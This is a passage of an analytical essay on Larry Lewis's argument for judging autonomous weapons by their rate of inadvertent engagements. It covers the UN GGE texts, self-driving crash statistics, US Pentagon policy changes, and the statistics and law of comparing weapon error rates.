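The idea that control extends beyond the trigger pull gained support in the UN talks, but nothing in the 2018 record shows that Lewis was responsible. That year's UN report lists six "touch points" between humans and machines. Four are the life-cycle stages in the chair's summary, and the other two, political direction beforehand and assessment afterwards, are stages that some delegations had wanted to add. Some delegations also warned against treating a human in the loop as a "silver bullet", which is close to Lewis's complaint about a panacea. However, the report attributes the touch points to a slide by the chair and does not include Lewis's paper in its list of documents. It records that CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence attended, but misprints the name as "CAN". The resemblance alone is weak evidence of Lewis's influence, because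 Roff and Moyes had made a similar case two years before him.

The touch points also differ from Lewis's proposal, because he wanted states to look at the targeting cycle. The delegations noted that autonomy could appear anywhere in targeting and needed further study, and some raised the connection between lethal systems and decision-support software. But they did not accept Lewis's strong claim, and they "generally viewed human control as core concept" for future work, according to the chair's summary. The summary states that spreading control over the touch points does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through all of them. It does not explain how investigators would divide responsibility after a particular attack.

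By 2025 the talks centred on a new phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the "judgment" preferred by the United States with the "control" that most other states wanted. Delegations were still debating its meaning in September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisionally agreed draft dated 18 December, sets out some of what the phrase requires. States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that a responsible chain of command operates the weapon. They should limit its types of target, its area and time of operation, and the number of engagements it may undertake autonomously. They should also be able to deactivate it in time or build in a mechanism such as self-destruction.

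The draft does not require a person to approve every engagement, which puts it closer to Lewis than to his critics. Roff and Moyes wanted a human order before each new attack, but the draft doesn't specify how many engagements can make up one attack. It also calls for human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle, and for internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, which partly answers the worry about accountability.

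The draft reflects other parts of Lewis's proposal less clearly. It does not specifically address the analysts and planners who develop targets. It tells states to reduce automation bias, or undue trust in a computer's output, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. A program like Maven would seem to fall outside the draft's definition of such weapons as long as a person decides whether to attack. The phrase "unintended engagements", which the US delegation had used in 2018, appears once, in the reason given for providing clear interfaces, guidance and training. The draft's central requirement is still human judgement and control.

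On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus, including a set of elements for a possible instrument. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the text for not reflecting all the progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

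The new report may bring some targeting software into the discussion after all. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The final version requires only that the components be "operating together" and able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains why the change could matter. A weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it, and the older wording excluded such optional components. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is best placed may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari thinks states might have to treat any part of such a network as a weapon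 component under the final wording, and review it legally, simply because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. The chair maintained that the new wording did not change the meaning.

Even on Sari's broad reading, a program that only advises a human would not by itself be an autonomous weapon. The network would have to be able to complete an attack without the operator. Sari's reading covers part of what worried Lewis, but not cases where a commander approves a computer's mistaken recommendation.

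The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which one diplomat from a country in favour of new law called "disappointing" but better than it might have been. The conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. If the experts keep the language on human judgement and control, that language could become a treaty obligation or remain advice that states are free to ignore.

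## Judging weapons by their outcomes

Lewis argues that states should judge autonomous weapons mainly by how often they attack people nobody meant to attack. Human control would then be a way to keep mistakes rare rather than an aim in itself. Complying with IHL would be the minimum, because the law tolerates honest mistakes. In his report for CNA, Lewis says that US forces regularly did more to protect civilians than the law required, and he wants states to hold autonomous weapons to that higher standard.

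### The lesson from self-driving cars

Lewis uses self-driving vehicles to show how a machine can follow the rules and still do badly. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, reported that self-driving cars crashed nearly five times as often per mile as conventional ones, yet were not at fault in any of the crashes. Lewis concludes that the cars obeyed the traffic rules but could not anticipate other people's bad driving. He also describes a self-driving bus that, on its first day on the road in November 2017, stopped for a delivery lorry, which then reversed into it. (Lewis mistakenly calls the lorry a taxi.) Careful drivers try to avoid a crash no matter who would be to blame, and Lewis wants the same "defensive driving" from weapons.

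The study was a weak basis for this. It covered 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, and Google's cars had driven 99 per cent of that distance, mainly on local roads in Mountain View, California. The fivefold gap is between 9.1 crashes per million miles for the self-driving cars and a national average of 1.9. But companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report every crash, while ordinary drivers often don't report minor ones. Schoettle and Sivak corrected for this and put the human rate at 4.1, which cuts the gap to a little over twofold, but Lewis does not mention the correction.

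The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates compatible with the data, ran from 4.5 to 16.3 for the self-driving cars and from 3.5 to 4.7 for the others. Because the intervals overlap, Schoettle and Sivak would not rule out that the self-driving cars were safer. That is rather cautious, since if the self-driving cars' true rate had been 4.1, they would have had 11 or more crashes over that distance only about 1 per cent of the time. The bigger problem is that the two groups drove in different conditions. The self-driving cars avoided snow, which should have helped them, but they spent most of their time on town streets, where minor collisions are more likely than on an open highway.

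The study also did not test Lewis's explanation. Other drivers hit the self-driving cars from behind in eight of the 11 crashes, and in eight the self-driving car was stationary or moving at no more than 5 mph, so better anticipation by the self-driving cars might not have helped much. Schoettle and Sivak thought the pattern was consistent with the opposite problem, that human drivers did not know what to expect from the automated cars.

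Newer figures, by contrast, favour driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates. Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million miles and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

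| Source | Self-driving miles | What counts as a crash | Self-driving cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak, to September 2015 | 1.2 million | Any crash (human rate corrected) | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

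Lewis's principle has held up better than his figure. Both newer counts include crashes that other drivers caused, because researchers now measure safety by how often cars crash, not how often they are at fault. Waymo's results also give some support to his worry about other people's driving. Its smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48 per cent, was in front-to-rear collisions, the main type in 2015, compared with a 96 per cent reduction at intersections.

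The verdict also depends on which outcome one counts. IIHS found a much bigger improvement in Phoenix (76 per cent) than in San Francisco (35 per cent), but Waymo's injury figures show a bigger improvement in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). Different periods and methods may explain some of this. A government comparing weapons would still have to decide whether to count incidents, injuries or deaths. Counting Lewis's "inadvertent engagements" gives a strike that kills one person the same weight as one that kills twenty.

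Wars produce much worse data than roads do. Even with national crash reports, IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates and judge which of 736 crashes were serious enough to include. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. Enemies in war also try to deceive each other, which drivers don't normally do. Lewis's report describes Iraqi forces in 2003 using human shields and misusing the symbols of humanitarian organisations. An enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets could exploit that knowledge, so a good safety record might not last.

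### The safety net

Lewis's military version of defensive driving is a "safety net" of overlapping safeguards, none of them enough alone. It starts with targeting practices from recent wars: waiting for a clearer picture when it is safe, checking for civilians who were missed earlier, and considering that the target may not be what it seems. Lewis wants forces to revise these practices as they gain experience with autonomous weapons.

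An autonomous weapon might be good at waiting, because it has no life of its own to protect. But somebody would have to turn "tactical patience" into instructions, such as how long the weapon should wait and what should make it hold fire. Waiting helped soldiers in Afghanistan because it gave them time to reconsider. A weapon that waits and then applies the same faulty test will still make the same mistake.

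Weapons that keep learning are also harder to test. Conventional testing is based on the assumption that the system won't change after it passes, but software that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Lewis says forces will need new methods to make such systems reliable and predictable, but he doesn't describe any. A force could switch off the learning before deployment and test the weapon again after each update. The test results would then stay relevant, but the force would lose much of the benefit of a weapon that adapts.

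Lewis's "crawl-walk-run" approach would have forces first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and against distinctive targets such as missiles, combat aircraft and armoured vehicles. They would study the results before trying anything harder. Lewis complains that the UN talks often dwelt on one of the hardest cases, telling insurgents without uniforms from civilians in a city. He points out that armies already match weapons to settings. In 2017 US forces dropped their "Mother of All Bombs" in a part of Afghanistan where they expected no civilians, and using it in a crowded city would pose a far greater risk to civilians.

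This is sensible advice, and a treaty could adopt it by limiting where such weapons may operate and what they may attack. The difficulty comes when a force wants to use them in a harder setting. Recognising a missile by its speed and path is a different task from deciding whether a man with a shovel is planting a bomb, so a thousand successful interceptions would be little evidence that a weapon could do the second. Lewis doesn't specify what record a weapon would need before a force could make that change. Air defence also carries a risk of fratricide, as he acknowledges and the Patriot shoot-down showed.

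People must carry out all these safeguards before anyone knows the outcome, and Lewis calls them "elements of human judgment". An international agreement based on outcomes would therefore have to require much of the same work as one based on human control.

### Where US policy stands

Another part of the safety net is national policy that goes beyond the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Lewis's example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy that introduced "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive also requires adequate training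 and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the directive works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

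An earlier order required the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to give up safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The Pentagon could still impose stricter limits on itself, but suppliers could require only that the use be lawful, a standard that Lewis considers insufficient.

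US institutions for protecting civilians have weakened more. In 2022 the Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. This was close to what Lewis had praised in Afghanistan. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

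*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that Hegseth ended the program against the officers' advice. Rose and Allam thought in August that it could be partially restored. The following month, the US sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Meanwhile, Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the planning for it in December.

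Safeguards set by national policy last only as long as the government wants them. Lewis thought banning autonomous weapons would be a mistake, but the end of the civilian-harm programme is a good argument for putting at least some of his safeguards into binding international law.

### Comparing error rates

Lewis proposes that states make it standard practice to compare how often autonomous and other weapons cause inadvertent engagements, much as he compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Such comparisons are difficult when mistakes are rare, because it then takes many engagements to measure how often they happen.

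In a hypothetical case, crewed systems make a mistake in 1 per cent of engagements, and an autonomous weapon completes 100 engagements without one. If the weapon's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 100 engagements without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 3 per cent. The perfect record therefore doesn't rule out a weapon almost three times as error-prone as the crewed systems. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes about 300 engagements without a mistake, because 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. If the weapon makes one mistake, it takes about 470.

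Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the engagements are alike and independent. Weapons of the same model share their software, so one flaw could cause the same mistake across a whole fleet. A software update could also make the earlier record obsolete.

Starting with easy missions, as Lewis recommends, would bias the comparison. Suppose crewed systems err in 0.2 per cent of easy missions and 2 per cent of hard ones, and carry out equal numbers of each, so their overall error rate is 1.1 per cent. An autonomous weapon that performs only easy missions and errs in 0.5 per cent of them would look more than twice as safe, even though it errs two and a half times as often as crewed systems do on easy missions. Analysts could avoid this bias by comparing only similar missions, but then they would have fewer engagements to work with.

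Deaths can also rise even when the error rate falls. If autonomous weapons are cheap and keep soldiers out of danger, commanders may attack more often. Ten times as many engagements at half the error rate would produce five times as many mistakes.

Judging a weapon by its outcomes also requires somebody to discover its mistakes. In Kunar, the district police told the soldiers an hour after the attack that they had hit children. When a US sniper killed a farmer in February 2010, Afghan police posted with the sniper team recognised the victim. If a weapon attacks far from any troops, nobody may discover its mistakes, and its recorded error rate will then be too low.

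Official counts of civilian deaths are already incomplete. The Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count excluded any deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Deaths from crewed weapons are undercounted too, so comparing them with deaths from autonomous weapons could mislead in either direction unless investigators look equally hard at both.

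Above all, outcome data arrive too late to help a force decide whether to use a weapon for the first time. Some civilians may die while the force collects the data. Tests and easy missions can reduce that risk, but states would have to approve the first attacks on other grounds.

### Autonomous weapons as a "feasible precaution"

If the comparison did favour autonomous weapons, Lewis writes that states "could have an obligation" to use them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon is a means of attack, so choosing one could be a feasible precaution if it is available and would endanger civilians less than the alternative.

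Supporters of a ban need to answer this, because a ban could take away the safer option. But an average rate doesn't determine what Article 57 requires in a particular attack. A weapon with an excellent record against ships may be a bad choice in a village. The clause Lewis quotes also concerns incidental harm, whereas in his main examples soldiers aimed at civilians by mistake. The separate duty to verify targets fits those cases better. In any case, the question of whether the law favors a weapon arises only if the weapon is lawful to use.

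### Whether fewer mistakes would be enough

Some opponents hold that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong however rarely it errs, and Human Rights Watch argues along these lines when it appeals to the victim's dignity. In his report for CNA, Lewis counters by citing *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. According to Lewis, they argue that states must make the risk from autonomous weapons as low as the available technology allows. If that risk is lower for non-combatants than the risk from human soldiers, they see no moral dilemma in using the weapons.

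This argument is most persuasive from the civilians' point of view. A family living near a military target would probably prefer the weapon less likely to hit their house, and might not see why they should face more danger so that a human can decide. But the argument is only about the risk to non-combatants. The objection about dignity also applies to enemy soldiers, who would still be killed by a weapon that never made a mistake.

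The duty to minimise risk could even count against full autonomy. Lewis compares autonomous weapons with human combatants, but software could also propose targets for a person to check. If that arrangement makes fewer mistakes than either the person or the machine alone, and there is time for the check, Simpson and Müller's principle and Article 57 would both favour keeping the person. Where the threat is a supersonic missile, there may be no time, and the case for autonomy is much stronger.

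Lewis (2018) returned to the common objections five months later in *AI and Autonomy in War*. He argued that popular concerns, including a lack of accountability and an inability to tell civilians from fighters, posed little real risk of civilian casualties or fratricide. He compared the debate to the oil company BP, where, three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking. In Lewis's view, the neglected dangers lie in how forces develop, test and use the technology. This is a useful warning about priorities, but he measures every concern by casualties, a standard that his critics dispute and that doesn't address the demand for a commander to answer for an unlawful killing.

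In the later paper, Lewis also warns that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque, as in "signature strikes", in which US forces attacked people because of their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they were. This would make his outcome standard harder to apply. If nobody can explain why a weapon targeted a particular person, investigators will struggle to tell whether the attack was a mistake, and so to calculate an error rate.

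Lewis, who according to Lawfare leads CNA's programme on civilian harm mitigation, still urges states in the August paper to look for ways AI could improve the conduct of war. He also uses the components of human control to organise the risks of AI and his advice on preventing mistakes, although in March he had asked diplomats to move away from the subject of human control.
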